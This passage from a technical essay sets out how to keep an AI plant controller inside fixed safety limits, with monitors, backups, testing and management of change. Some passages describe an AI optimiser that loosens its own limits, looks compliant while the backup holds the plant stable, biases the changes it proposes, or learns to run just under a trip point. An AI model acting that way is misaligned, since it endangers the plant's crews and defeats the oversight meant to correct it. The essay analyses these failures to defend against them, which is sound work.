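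The usual response is *hysteresis*, which means using different thresholds for taking control away from the AI and giving it back. This slows the cycle but doesn't remove its cause. If the AI loses control at 90 °C and regains it only at 80 °C, and the tank warms and cools by 1 °C per minute, each full cycle takes 20 minutes. That is still three handovers an hour, which no crew should accept.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *unlatched* systems, which return control as soon as the danger has passed, from *latched* ones, which wait for a separate release condition that might be a fixed time, a particular state of the plant or a person's decision. Auto GCAS is unlatched. It holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain and then returns control. This suits a pilot who was briefly distracted, but an AI that caused the problem will probably cause it again under the same conditions,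 because the model has not changed.

For the reactor, a reasonable rule would let the AI resume on its own after a brief fault in its data connection, once fresh readings had arrived for several minutes. After any handover that the AI's own commands had caused, the monitor would hold control with the backup until four things were true:

- The temperature has stayed between 75 and 85 °C for half an hour.
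- Someone has found the cause and recorded it.
- The AI's proposed commands, which the software logs but doesn't send, have stayed within the envelope during that time.
- An operator has approved the return.

The third condition is useful and easy to check, but it can mislead because the AI may propose sensible commands while the backup keeps the plant stable, then drive the plant back to the state where the AI went wrong before. Returning control to the AI at most once per day would limit how often this could happen.

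### Where people can step in

CISA's December 2025 guidance advises building in points where a person must intervene whenever an AI is actively updating control logic, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or a change in the plant's state could each trigger an intervention.

Operator approval belongs at points where the plant can safely wait, and automatic action has to cover the rest. When the reactor's startup ends, for example, the AI could hold the feed at 3 kg/min until an operator approves full flow. Waiting there is harmless, so the operator can take an hour. An approval step partway through a temperature rise would be dangerous, since 46 kg of stored feed could heat the tank by 9 °C while the operator was reading the screen.

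CISA also tells owners to make sure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and to set thresholds for doing so when the AI's outputs become too poor or unsafe. It doesn't give figures for these thresholds. For the reactor, the monitor might switch to non-AI control whenever the temperature has been more than 5 °C from its target for 15 minutes. This threshold is far inside the hard limits, and it would catch a model that had slowly become less accurate as the plant changed.

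A fallback is useful only if people can operate it. The agencies want existing safety and incident plans to include procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI, and they want staff to keep up their manual skills. They also say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings, partly because they can produce plausible but false information. The guidance is voluntary and based on the agencies' judgement rather than on trials, but most of it is ordinary good practice for any new control software.

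### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's cooling system combines several of these responses in a commercial plant. Besides the local check on the instruction the AI sent every five minutes, Gamble and Gao describe a filter inside the AI. The AI estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. This filter was weaker protection than the local check because it relied on the AI's own estimate.

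Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the system would fall back to the conventional rule-based automation that had run the cooling before. This is close to a Simplex design, with the advantage that the backup had already been in service for years. Gamble and Gao reported energy savings of about 12% at first and around 30% after some months.

The AI achieved those savings within a deliberately narrow operating range, so an AI can be useful under strict limits. However, the company reported the savings itself, and cooling is relatively easy to control because a five-minute cycle is fast enough. The distillation column at ENEOS is a harder case because, before the AI took over, conventional loops couldn't control part of it well. In both plants, engineers added the AI to a process that people could already run without it. A new plant designed around an AI wouldn't have that fallback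 unless its owners paid to build and maintain one.

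## Why the controller must not learn or adjust its own limits

Suppose the example reactor's AI has run for two years without a single trip at 105 °C. The owners want to run hotter, and someone suggests letting the AI use its data from those years to work out a better limit for itself. The suggestion deserves a proper answer, because the AI may well predict the tank's everyday behaviour better than any engineer can.

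### What the AI may not change

The AI may not alter the rule that defines the limits. A rule that people fixed in advance may still give different numbers in different conditions. For the reactor's upper temperature limit, such a rule could be:

limit = 118 − 12 ÷ f

Here f is the contents as a fraction of a full tank, 118 is the damage point minus the thermometer error, and 12 is the heating in °C from 60 kg of feed in a full tank. The limit is 106 °C for a full tank and 94 °C for a half-full one. The limit may change throughout the day as f changes, but the rule for calculating it stays the same.

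The AI must have no way to rewrite the formula that sets the temperature limit, its constants or its inputs. It can still drain the tank, because that changes the true level, and the limit should change with it. But if the formula used the AI's own estimate of the level, mistaking a half-full tank for a full one would raise the limit from 94 to 106 °C, even though the formula had not changed.

### An optimiser gains by loosening a limit

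Most limits reduce production, so an optimiser can increase production by loosening them. Suppose the reactor's 8-minute timer on cold running interrupts the feed twice a week, for 15 minutes each time. That is 26 hours of lost production a year. If the AI could lengthen the timer to 20 minutes, it would recover those hours, but the tank could then hold enough unreacted feed to pass the damage point after a trip at 105 °C.

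Designers can add a penalty for runaways to the AI's score. If the longer timer has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a runaway, the penalty has to exceed 26 ÷ 0.001 = 26,000 hours of production, or about three years' worth, before the AI scores higher by leaving the timer alone. Designers could choose a larger penalty, but the calculation also uses the AI's own estimate of the chance, and if that estimate is 100 times too low, the penalty has to be 100 times larger.

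This argument applies to a learner whose score includes production. A separate model that only estimates the damage point is not rewarded for a high estimate. But if its owners train several versions and keep the one that stops the plant least often, they will tend to select a loose limit, even though no version was trained to produce one.

### Operating data stop short of the damage

A plant with a working monitor produces almost no data from outside its limits. The reactor's records may contain millions of readings between 75 and 85 °C and none above 105 °C. In these records, more feed means steadily more heat, and nothing would lead a model to predict that the contents start decomposing at 120 °C.

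Harmless runs above the limit are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If n runs all end without harm, the true chance of harm per run could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. After 60 harmless runs at 110 °C, it could still be 5%. Lowering that upper bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless runs, or 82 years at one a day. Most of those runs would also have little unreacted feed in the tank, so they wouldn't test the worst case.

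Suppose the software raised the limit by 1 °C after every month without harm. The worst-case peak, which is 14 °C above the limit, would reach the damage point after the first increase and pass it after the second. The reactor might then run for years before the worst case happened.

Simulators and laboratory tests can supply the missing examples. A chemist can heat a few grams of the mixture until it decomposes, at little risk. That would make a learned limit more believable, but engineers can use the same result directly in the margin calculation. The argument is also weaker for mild, frequent harms, such as spoiled batches, because a plant has plenty of data on those.

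### A proof covers only the limits it was made for

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use a simulated rover that must stay at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. Its backup controller brakes to a stop. At the top speed of 0.8 metres per second and a braking rate of 1.6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is:

0.8² ÷ (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 metres

The backup therefore has to take over while the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away, which includes 0.01 metres for gaps between the sensors. If a learner changed this limit to 0.30 metres, the rover might stop only 0.09 metres from the obstacle. The backup would have worked perfectly, but nobody had shown that it could recover from 0.30 metres.

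A proof can cover a range of limits, however. Every upper limit from 95 to 105 °C passes the reactor's margin calculation, so the calculation would still hold if a learner moved the limit within that range. The real limit would then be 105 °C, which stays fixed. Software could also repeat the proof for each new value. Phan and colleagues cite work that preserves a verification result while a learner updates its model of the surroundings. In that case, the learner must not be able to change the checking procedure or the assumptions it uses.

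### One fault can corrupt the control and the protection

Suppose the AI's thermometer registers only 80% of any rise above 80 °C, so the AI runs the tank hotter than its readings show. If the AI also learns the heating per kilogram of feed from those readings, it gets 0.16 °C instead of 0.2 °C, which raises the calculated limit for a full tank from 106 °C to about 108 °C. At a reading of 108 °C, the true temperature is already 115 °C, and the feed could raise it to 127 °C. A monitor with its own thermometer and the fixed figure of 0.2 °C would act at a true temperature of 107 °C or less.

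An attacker can do the same thing on purpose. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) describes software that bans propaganda accounts and learns from live data. An opponent could run accounts that the software correctly bans, but whose messages also train it to ban innocent accounts the opponent has chosen. CISA lists a similar risk in industrial control, where manipulated data or models could bypass functional safety measures.

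This is mainly an argument against sharing instruments and training data. A second model with its own would avoid much of the problem, for the same reason that a monitor needs its own equipment, but its data would still have the gap above 105 °C.

### Nobody has approved a limit that moved by itself

Someone has to answer for each hard limit, and that person needs to know what it is. If software revised a reactor's limit every hour, it would produce 8,760 versions a year. After an accident, investigators would have to find out which version was in force, and it might be one that no engineer had ever seen.

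People can approve a rule in advance without seeing every number it will produce, so this argument doesn't rule out all automatic change. European practice for medical devices has moved in this direction. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, a law firm's commentary, describes official guidance under which certain changes that the manufacturer determined beforehand need not count as changes to the approved device. It adds that assessment bodies still tend to be strict. The approach works only if reviewers can foresee how far the changes may go, so it doesn't justify a limit that could take any value.

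The gap in the data and the risk of shared faults seem the most persuasive of these five arguments. Better incentives would not remove either. The proof and the approval are easier to extend if people set the outer range first.

### The European Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), already contains a version of this rule. Annex III sets the safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it into service in the EU. Under section 1.2.1, the manufacturer establishes the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change the settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including "during the machinery or related product learning phase".

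The law lets a machine adjust a setting if the change could not create a hazard, which leaves room for some automatic tightening. The ban also applies to human operators, so in that respect it goes further than the claim made here.

The regulation sets further requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. They must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Their software-based safety systems must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. For control systems generally, the regulation requires a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, which must remain available for five years after each upload. An investigator could use that log to see which rules the machine was running.

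The regulation covers machinery, which roughly means an assembly of linked parts with a drive system and at least one moving part. A pump or a stirrer would normally qualify, but a whole chemical process might not. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Dealers may keep selling machines that reached the market before that date under the older directive.

In many position papers, industry groups called for a delay to section 1.2.1 and to section 1.1.9, which protects safety software against corruption, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The Commission answered in April 2026 that it foresaw no delay. A technical standard for the two sections was due for publication in October 2026.

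In July 2026 the European Union amended the Machinery Regulation through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment exempts machinery from most of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In exchange, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment does not rewrite or postpone section 1.2.1. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French occupational risk organisation, confirms that the essential safety requirements still apply in full.

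### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

Most industrial models learn only during training, and their developers freeze the models' internal numbers before putting them into use. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so people disagree about whether the term covers these models.

Annex I of the regulation puts learned components with self-evolving behaviour on its strictest list if they ensure a safety function. The manufacturer can't certify such a component alone and must involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that assesses products. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) counts six categories of machinery with this obligation, two of them for self-evolving systems. *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, an article from the IoT M2M Council, a trade association, describes the treatment of these systems as central to the new rules for machinery.

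On the narrow reading, a model is self-evolving only if it keeps learning after deployment, so a frozen model does not qualify. This fits the ordinary meaning of the words. IBF Solutions, a compliance consultancy, emphasises that a product's functions may change after it reaches the market, and quotes a passage in Annex III about hazards from the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour.

Intertek (2025) argues for the wide reading, under which a model that learned its behaviour before sale counts even if it never changes again. It reasons that the unpredictability comes from how developers made the model, regardless of when the learning took place. This is a fair point about the risk, but it is less convincing as an interpretation of the text. Intertek also sells certification and would gain customers under the wide reading.

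The Commission is preparing an official but non-binding guide to the regulation. Its guidance on AI was still pending in April 2026. Until a court or the Commission settles the matter, a cautious manufacturer would plan for the wide reading.

The dispute affects who certifies a model more than whether it may change its limits. A frozen model can't rewrite its settings by learning, so it satisfies that part of section 1.2.1 on either reading. The strict list covers only components that ensure a safety function. If the reactor's AI sets the feed while a separate monitor enforces the limits, the AI probably stays off the list, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to keep the AI and the monitor separate.

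### What fixed limits cost

Fixed limits do waste capacity. Suppose the reactor's jacket can remove 1.4 °C per minute on the ten hottest days of the year and 2 °C per minute on the others. Each kilogram of feed adds 0.2 °C of heating, so a fixed limit that is safe all year can be at most 7 kg/min. On the other 355 days, the plant gives up 30% of the feed it could safely take.

A fixed rule that uses the temperature of the cooling water would recover most of that loss without any learning, but it would not account for ageing. Over several years, deposits build up inside the jacket, so it removes less heat at the same water temperature. Engineers can add a measurement of the jacket's performance to the rule, but only if they have thought of deposits. A learning system might detect a change that nobody had anticipated. Leaving a limit unchanged therefore has its own risks, because the plant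 changes over time.

People can also be slow to update a limit. BP's documented pressure limit for the Texas City tower, for example, was out of date. A system that compared the documented limit with the permitted pressure every night would have caught this, without authority to change either figure.

### Manheim's dynamic safety envelopes

Manheim starts from the problem that a fast system loses the advantage that justified it if a person has to approve every action. He describes two existing ways to avoid this. In the first, engineers understand the system well enough to prove an envelope safe. For example, a self-driving car can steer freely as long as it always keeps enough distance to stop if the car ahead brakes as hard as physically possible. The second is a rough cutoff, such as the circuit breaker that limits how far prices may move on a financial market. A rough cutoff needs no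 model of the system but guarantees much less.

His proposal lies between them. Automated systems assess current conditions and set limits to suit them, possibly with human oversight. The limits change less often than individual decisions, at a pace at which people can take in a broader shift. Statistical tests check the incoming data for sudden changes. When they detect one, the system either stops and waits for a review or leaves the suspect data out of its training.

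The envelope stays fixed between reviews. Manheim also suggests that someone other than the controller's owner could run it, such as a regulator or an industry consortium. This avoids the worst problem, because the controller isn't setting its own limits. But if the envelope is a trained approximation, the gap in the data remains. Manheim calls the idea a stopgap and says that, to his knowledge, no such system existed in 2018. His paper proposes the idea but includes no experiment, so it can't show how often the tests would miss a slow change.

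### Exploring safely with a Gaussian process

*Safe exploration* means trying new settings only when the evidence so far suggests they are safe. It often uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried setting and gives a standard deviation for that prediction. The standard deviation grows with distance from the settings already tried.

Suppose the reactor gets feed from a new supplier, and engineers want to know how much it can take without reaching the 95 °C alarm. Trials at 5 and 6 kg/min gave peaks of 83 and 85 °C. The software permits a new trial only if the prediction plus two standard deviations stays below 95 °C:

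| Illustrative trial | Predicted peak | Standard deviation | Cautious estimate | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 kg/min | 87 °C | 2 °C | 91 °C | Yes |
| 8 kg/min, before the trial at 7 | 89 °C | 4 °C | 97 °C | No |
| 8 kg/min, after the trial at 7 | 89 °C | 2 °C | 93 °C | Yes |

The permitted range of feed grows as the software learns, but people choose the 95 °C threshold, the two standard deviations and the first trials. They also choose an assumption about how smoothly the temperature responds to the feed, which is the weak point. A runaway is a sudden change, and a model based on smooth behaviour won't predict it from trials at lower temperatures. The method is therefore suitable for finding a good setting inside the hard limits, but it should never be used to search for the damage point.

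A margin of two standard deviations also leaves a 2.3% chance that a trial right at the edge will exceed 95 °C. Over twenty independent trials at the edge, the chance of exceeding it at least once is about 37%. Engineers can accept that risk for an alarm with a hard limit behind it.

### Adaptive and learned barrier functions

An *adaptive barrier function* keeps the formula for the boundary and updates a constant in it. In the reactor, the uncertain constant is the heating per kilogram of feed. At first, engineers might know only that it is between 0.18 and 0.25 °C. The monitor has to use the worst value, which gives a limit of 118 − 60 × 0.25 = 103 °C for a full tank. Months of data might narrow the range to between 0.19 and 0.21 °C, and the limit could then rise to just over 105 °C.

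Narrowing the range from measurements is a modest and fairly safe kind of learning, as long as the damage point, the formula and the original range stay fixed and the measurements come from the monitor's own instruments. It fails if the plant changes and the monitor keeps using the narrowed range. For example, a delivery of stronger feed would make the old data misleading, so the monitor should return to the original range whenever the supplier changes.

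A *learned* barrier function goes much further, because software fits the whole boundary to examples of safe and unsafe states. People set only the examples and the definition of "unsafe". Phan and colleagues discuss a related design, in which a correction layer between the controller and the plant changes the controller's output only as much as its constraints require. They note that this design has no formal guarantee of safety, because it approximates the constraint from data.

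### From setpoints to anomaly detection

CISA appears to endorse something like a learned limit. Its guidance is that once a plant has well-developed procedures, its software safety thresholds can move from setpoints towards anomaly detection, which flags readings that differ from the usual pattern and can catch more sophisticated faults.

The remark comes in advice on detecting drift and security problems in AI systems. The same document tells owners to maintain thresholds for safe behaviour and to define when the plant should return to non-AI control. The more sensible reading is that anomaly detection can replace simple software thresholds for spotting subtle faults. The guidance doesn't specify which limits must remain fixed, so owners must decide.

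A limit calculated from recent readings can drift with the process and raise false alarms, which is a reason to keep the hard limits. Suppose a detector flags any temperature more than three standard deviations from the recent average. With an average of 80 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, it acts above 86 °C. If the tank drifts up to 100 °C over a year and the average follows, it acts only above 106 °C. If it checked once a minute and the readings were independent and normally distributed, it would also raise about four false alarms a day. That rate would be acceptable for log entries but far too high for automatic shutdowns.

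### Letting the AI tighten but not loosen

A popular compromise lets the AI make the envelope stricter and never more permissive. For an upper limit the rule is short:

limit in force = the lower of the people's limit and the AI's limit

If the AI proposes 98 °C, the limit becomes 98 °C, but if it proposes 112 °C, the limit stays at 105 °C. The AI may also withdraw its own tightening, since that only restores the value people chose. This arrangement uses whatever the AI has learned about an ageing jacket, and an error appears at first to only reduce production.

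But tightening a limit can also cause harm. In the Iberian blackout, some generators had tighter voltage protection than the rules allowed, and their early disconnection worsened conditions for the rest. In the reactor, if the AI cut the time limit on cold running from 8 minutes to 5, a normal seven-minute warm-up with the feed open would fail every time, and the crew would be tempted to bypass the timer. CISA warns that false alarms from an AI could cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents.

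Tightening some limits can make the plant less safe. A lower maximum on cooling water leaves the reactor less able to get rid of heat, and a stricter rate limit on commands can delay corrections until the plant oscillates. An attacker who can't loosen any limits might still poison the data so that the limits tighten until the plant can't run.

People should therefore list the limits that the AI may tighten, decide which direction is safe for each, and set a floor. For this reactor, it would be better to let the AI lower only the maximum on its own feed command. A mistake would then reduce output without causing a trip, and the 105 °C trip setting would not change.

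### Letting the AI propose changes

The AI can also suggest a new limit and leave the decision to people. CISA advises putting recommendations from more passive AI systems through the plant's existing change-management procedure. This handles stale limits better than a tighten-only rule because limits can be loosened as well as tightened. The old limit stays in force until someone approves a change.

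An optimiser's proposals are a biased sample. Suppose the AI considers 100 possible changes that all leave the same true margin, and its estimates of that margin have a standard deviation of 2 °C. If it proposes the change with the largest estimated margin, that estimate will be about 5 °C too high on average, because choosing the largest estimate favours those that err upwards. This happens even if the AI's estimates are unbiased overall, and an engineer who checks its arithmetic will find no error. Reviewers need a new estimate, either from data that played no part in choosing the proposal or from the margin calculation.

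### Letting the controller learn behind a fixed monitor

The *Neural Simplex Architecture* separates what may learn from what may not. As in the ordinary Simplex design, a decision module switches from a neural controller to a verified backup when the neural controller's next command would lead to a state from which the backup might not recover. The new part is a module that retrains the neural controller while the backup is in charge. It works like this:

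1. The neural controller proposes a command that the decision module judges unrecoverable.
2. The backup takes over, so the command never reaches the plant.
3. The retraining module records the command with a large penalty and updates the neural controller.
4. The neural controller keeps proposing commands without sending them. The module simulates each one for a single step and learns from the result.
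5. Control returns when the plant is far enough from the switching boundary, or when a simulation predicts no new switch in the near future.

The retraining never touches the backup or the condition for switching to it. In Phan and colleagues' rover experiment, the system ran from 10,000 random starting positions in a field of 12 obstacles. The backup had to take over in 456 of those runs, which produced about 71,000 updates to the controller. The team then tested the controller from 1,000 starting positions without the protection:

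| Rover controller, 1,000 test runs | Before retraining | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than another three million samples of ordinary training, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover had encountered. Eight failures in 1,000 runs are still far too many for a controller with no backup, so it needs the monitor even after retraining.

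A second experiment simulated an artificial pancreas. The team deliberately stopped the initial training early, and the controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none after it. The poor starting point makes the improvement look larger than it would for a well-trained controller. The team also counted only low blood glucose as unsafe, and the backup turned the insulin off, which the limits on real insulin pumps show is safe for a few hours at most.

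The penalty in the third step proved essential in a test with a simulated pendulum. The team also trained controllers the more obvious way, by replacing each unrecoverable command with the backup's command and having the controllers learn from the replacement. All 1,000 test runs of these controllers ended in an unrecoverable command, while controllers that had been penalised for their own mistakes produced none. If a filter corrects a controller's commands during training without penalising the mistakes, the controller may never learn where the boundary is.

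The later paper *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) favors retraining on the backup's own commands while the backup is in control, because this requires no simulation of the plant. Phan and colleagues avoided those commands because a controller that imitates the backup may perform no better than the backup. Engineers with a good simulator of their plant could use Phan's approach, but those without one might have to retrain on the backup's commands and accept lower performance.

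These results come from simulations with known equations, and the guarantee holds only if the real plant behaves like its model. Phan and colleagues left deviations from the model to future work. Even so, this is the most convincing of the compromises, because a mistake in the learning can't move the boundary.

Even if the AI can't move the boundary, it can change how often the plant runs close to it. The penalty applies only to commands that would trigger a switch, so if the reactor earns more when it runs hot, the AI may learn to hold the tank just below the limit. The plant would then need the 105 °C trip more often, and the trip would probably fail sooner. Engineers can prevent this by starting the penalty well inside the boundary and by fixing the AI's operating range as well as its hard limits.

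## Testing the envelope and changing it by human decision

The example reactor's envelope now has about a dozen limits, all calculated on paper. Before the AI moves the feed valve, people have to show that the limits hold on the real equipment. Later, they have to notice when the plant no longer matches the calculations and change the limits without weakening them.

### Five tests in order

The tests run from cheap and harmless to expensive and risky. CISA recommends a similar progression for AI in industrial control: begin on equipment built for testing, move to realistic non-production systems with real hardware connected, and only then test in production. The guidance leaves the pass marks to the owner. A plant should write them down before it starts, because a team that has spent a month on a test will want to accept the result. For the reactor they might be:

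| Test | What it can reveal | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Review each limit against its recorded reason | Missing or outdated assumptions | A second engineer gets the same number, and the monitor contains that number |
| Simulate with a worst-case command source | Gaps between limits | No run reaches a damage point |
| Inject faults on real hardware | Slow valves, wiring errors, failures nobody planned for | Every fault leads to the specified action within the response time |
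| Run the AI in advice-only mode | Bad advice and false trips | Three months, including a startup, without advice that would have led to a hard limit |
| Grant authority in stages | Problems that appear only when the AI's commands affect the plant | Each stage ends without a trip caused by the AI |

The review needs an engineer who didn't set the limits. That person recalculates each limit, asks what keeps each assumption true, and reads the value and its units from the monitor itself. Units are easy to get wrong. When Bayer CropScience installed a new control system at its pesticide unit in West Virginia in 2008, one operator found that a vessel's level now appeared in gallons instead of percent full. CSB reports that operators attached paper conversion sheets to the console, and that some hadn't been made when the unit exploded that August.

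The simulation replaces the AI with a program that searches for commands that would damage the plant. A well-trained AI would be a poor test because it rarely goes near the limits, much as Saab's test pilots moved the stick less in the simulator than in the air. Random commands aren't much better, since their effects tend to average out. The search program is a more demanding test because it simulates a sequence of commands, keeps the changes that raised the peak temperature, and repeats this thousands of times.

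In the reactor, the search might find that it can hold the tank just below 70 °C at full feed until the 8-minute timer has almost run out, and then let the tank warm while the cooling is off. The tank holds up to 42 kg of unreacted feed at that point. If none of it reacts until the thermometer reads 105 °C, the peak is:

105 + 2 (thermometer reads low) + 2 (feed arriving during the response) + 8.4 (unreacted feed) = 117.4 °C

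A full tank passes, but a half-full tank without a lower cap on its feed would reach about 128 °C, so this test would expose the missing level limit even if the reviewer had overlooked it. The search should also vary the plant, using the slowest valve and the largest thermometer error the specification permits. It can still miss a bad sequence, so a clean result is strong evidence but not proof.

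For the third test, engineers connect the real monitor, wiring and feed valve to a simulated tank, an arrangement known as *hardware in the loop*. They then break things on purpose:

| Injected fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| One thermometer freezes at 80 °C while the tank warms | The monitor closes the feed valve once the two thermometers differ by more than 4 °C |
| Readings reach the AI ten minutes late | The monitor rejects commands based on them and hands over to the backup controller |
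| The AI stalls but its heartbeat continues | The monitor detects that the commands rest on old readings, and hands over |
| The feed valve sticks open | The separate shutoff valve closes |
| The monitor loses power | The spring closes the feed valve |

The measured response time should include the valve's closing, since the monitor can send the command in milliseconds but the valve may take most of a minute to close. Tests should also cover pairs of faults, because two faults can occur together. Twenty single faults make 190 pairs, which a test rig can work through over a few nights. The last step is a run on the real reactor with a harmless liquid in place of feed, which can reveal problems missing from the simulation, such as a hand valve left closed.

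In advice-only mode, the AI reads live data and makes recommendations while conventional control runs the plant. Over months of operation, engineers pass each recommendation through the monitor and count how many it would have changed and how many false trips it would have caused. However, this doesn't test how errors build on each other, because nobody carries out the bad advice. For example, an AI that always recommends 0.2 kg/min more than the present flow would look slightly wrong every minute in advice-only mode, but if it controlled the plant, it would add 2 kg/min in ten minutes.

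The AI's authority should therefore grow slowly. It might start with 2% of the valve's range on either side of the operator's value, on day shifts only, then get 5%, then 10%. If the AI caused a trip, it would go back a stage. It should be given control of startups last, since the explosions at Texas City and the Bayer unit both happened during startups. The hard limits stay the same at every stage.

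### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the protection fails with probability p each time the plant needs it. The chance that it works n times in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the protection failed on 1% of demands, it would handle 299 demands in a row without a failure just under 5% of the time. After about 300 demands without a failure, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 100 demands.

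| Claimed chance of failure per demand | Demands with no failure | Demands with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

A reactor that reaches 105 °C once in 20 years would take 6,000 years to produce 300 real demands on the safety system, so engineers have to create demands artificially. At ten minutes each, 300 artificial trips take 50 hours.

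The arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the demands the plant will meet. Sending the same signal to the same software 300 times is close to a single test, because the software does the same thing each time. The tests should vary the level, the speed of warming, the position of the valve and the fault behind the demand. They also have to include every part the claim covers. If engineers test the logic 300 times but close the real valve only 60 times to spare it wear, they can claim only that the valve fails less than about 5% of the time.

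After a failed test and a repair, the count of test demands should start again for whatever the repair could have affected, because the repaired system is a different one. Retraining the AI doesn't reset the count, because the AI didn't generate the demands. A new model may still reach the limits more often, so the last two tests have to check for this.

Three hundred perfect trips at 110 °C would show only that the trip works. Evidence that 110 °C is safe has to come from the review and the simulation.

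### Watching the envelope in service

Equipment that passed every test can fail quietly afterwards. A *proof test* is a periodic check that looks for such hidden failures. A fault that appears at a random time between two tests stays hidden for half the interval on average, so for a single device:

average chance of failure when needed ≈ failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

Suppose the feed valve sticks open once in 50 years on average. With a test every year, the average chance that it is stuck when it has to close is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 1%. With a test every three months, it is 0.25%. Both figures are correct only if the test finds every fault. If an annual test finds 90% of them and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years, the average chance rises from 1% to 1.9%.

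CISA advises owners to log the inputs and outputs of AI components, set performance indicators and review them regularly with operators and vendors. For the envelope itself, five indicators cover most of what can go wrong:

| Indicator | When to investigate |
|---|---|
| Interventions by the monitor | The count rises, or falls without an explanation |
| Time spent near each limit | The AI spends more time there than it did in testing |
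| False trips | Crews start to assume that a trip is false |
| Bypasses | One outlasts its approved time, or the same one keeps coming back |
| Proof tests | A test fails, is late, or shows the valve slowing down |

The time a plant spends near its limits is a useful measure because real trips are rare. A plant may go years with only one trip, but it produces readings every day. An AI that has begun to hold the tank at 98 °C has changed the risk long before a trip occurs.

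CISA also wants owners to compare the number of false positives with the number of true positives. Suppose the reactor has one real demand a year, plus the three to four false trips expected from ten single sensors. Only about one trip in five would be real, and a crew would soon learn to expect false ones.

### When the intervention count falls

Suppose the monitor corrected the AI's commands 20 times a month in spring and twice a month in autumn. The AI may have improved, or the monitor may have stopped catching bad commands, perhaps because a sensor has stuck or somebody has loosened a limit.

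The raw commands, recorded before the monitor changes them, usually show whether the AI has improved or the monitor is missing bad commands. If the AI has improved, its commands will have moved away from the limits, but if the monitor is at fault, the log will still contain bad commands that went uncorrected. Engineers can check this by running the log through a separate copy of the rules, using readings from a thermometer that the monitor doesn't use. The copy should flag the same commands that the monitor corrected.

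A more direct check is to send the monitor a bad command at random times and see whether it responds. In the reactor, a test program could command slightly more feed than the cap allows. The monitor should reduce the amount every time, and if it doesn't, the extra feed is too small to matter.

The number of interventions can also fall because there was less to correct. The AI may have run for fewer hours, or the weather may have been mild, so it is more useful to compare interventions per hour of AI control under similar conditions. The number can also fall by chance. If interventions happen independently and average four a month, a month with none has a probability of about 2% and is worth investigating. If they average one a month, the probability is 37%, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation only after three empty months in a row.

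### Changing a limit step by step

Some limits should change when the plant does. *Management of change* is the formal procedure for this. OSHA's process safety rule requires employers to consider the technical basis of a change, its effect on safety, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it.

Suppose a faster feed valve cuts the reactor's response time from 60 to 30 seconds, and the plant manager wants to raise the upper limit from 105 to 106 °C.

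1. *Request.* The manager writes down the proposed limit, the reason for it, and every other limit that shares its assumptions.
2. *Evidence.* Engineers time the new valve over many closings, hot and cold, and use the slowest result instead of the average. Half as much feed now arrives during the response, so the worst case is 106 + 2 + 1 + 10 = 119 °C.
3. *Independent review.* Someone who doesn't report to the manager repeats the calculation from the raw data. The reviewer also reruns the half-full case with its lower feed cap, which again peaks at about 119 °C.
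4. *Approval.* A named person accepts responsibility for the limit. The AI can't do this, because it gains from a looser one.
5. *Retest.* The team repeats the simulation and the fault tests that involve the valve. Its count of successful closings starts again at zero.
6. *Record.* The old limit, the new one, the evidence and the names go into the file. Crews learn about the change before it takes effect.
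7. *Reversal.* The old settings stay ready to load. If a later test finds the valve taking longer than the new limit assumes, the limit goes back to 105 °C the same day.

People often skip the last step, although it takes little work if they prepare it beforehand. An operator should be able to reduce the feed immediately, without this paperwork.

A new version of the AI model is a change too, even when the supplier calls it routine. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many models come from outside companies that can update them without the system owner's control. The owner then can't assume that the assessed configuration is still the one running. The paper is mainly concerned with large general-purpose models, and a frozen model on the plant's own computer is easier to keep unchanged. For either kind, the contract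 should let the plant refuse an update until the new version has been through advice-only mode.

### Approving a number or approving a method

The safety limits of an American nuclear plant are part of its operating licence, so the operator needs a licence amendment to change one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the operator applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with an analysis of whether the change would significantly increase the probability or consequences of a known accident, make a new kind of accident possible, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. The public gets notice and can ask for a hearing, and the Commission reviews the new limit before it takes effect.

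Power lines need a different approach because their safe limit changes with the weather. Current heats a line, and the surrounding air cools it. As a rough guide, if only the air temperature changes:

safe current ∝ √(highest permitted line temperature − air temperature)

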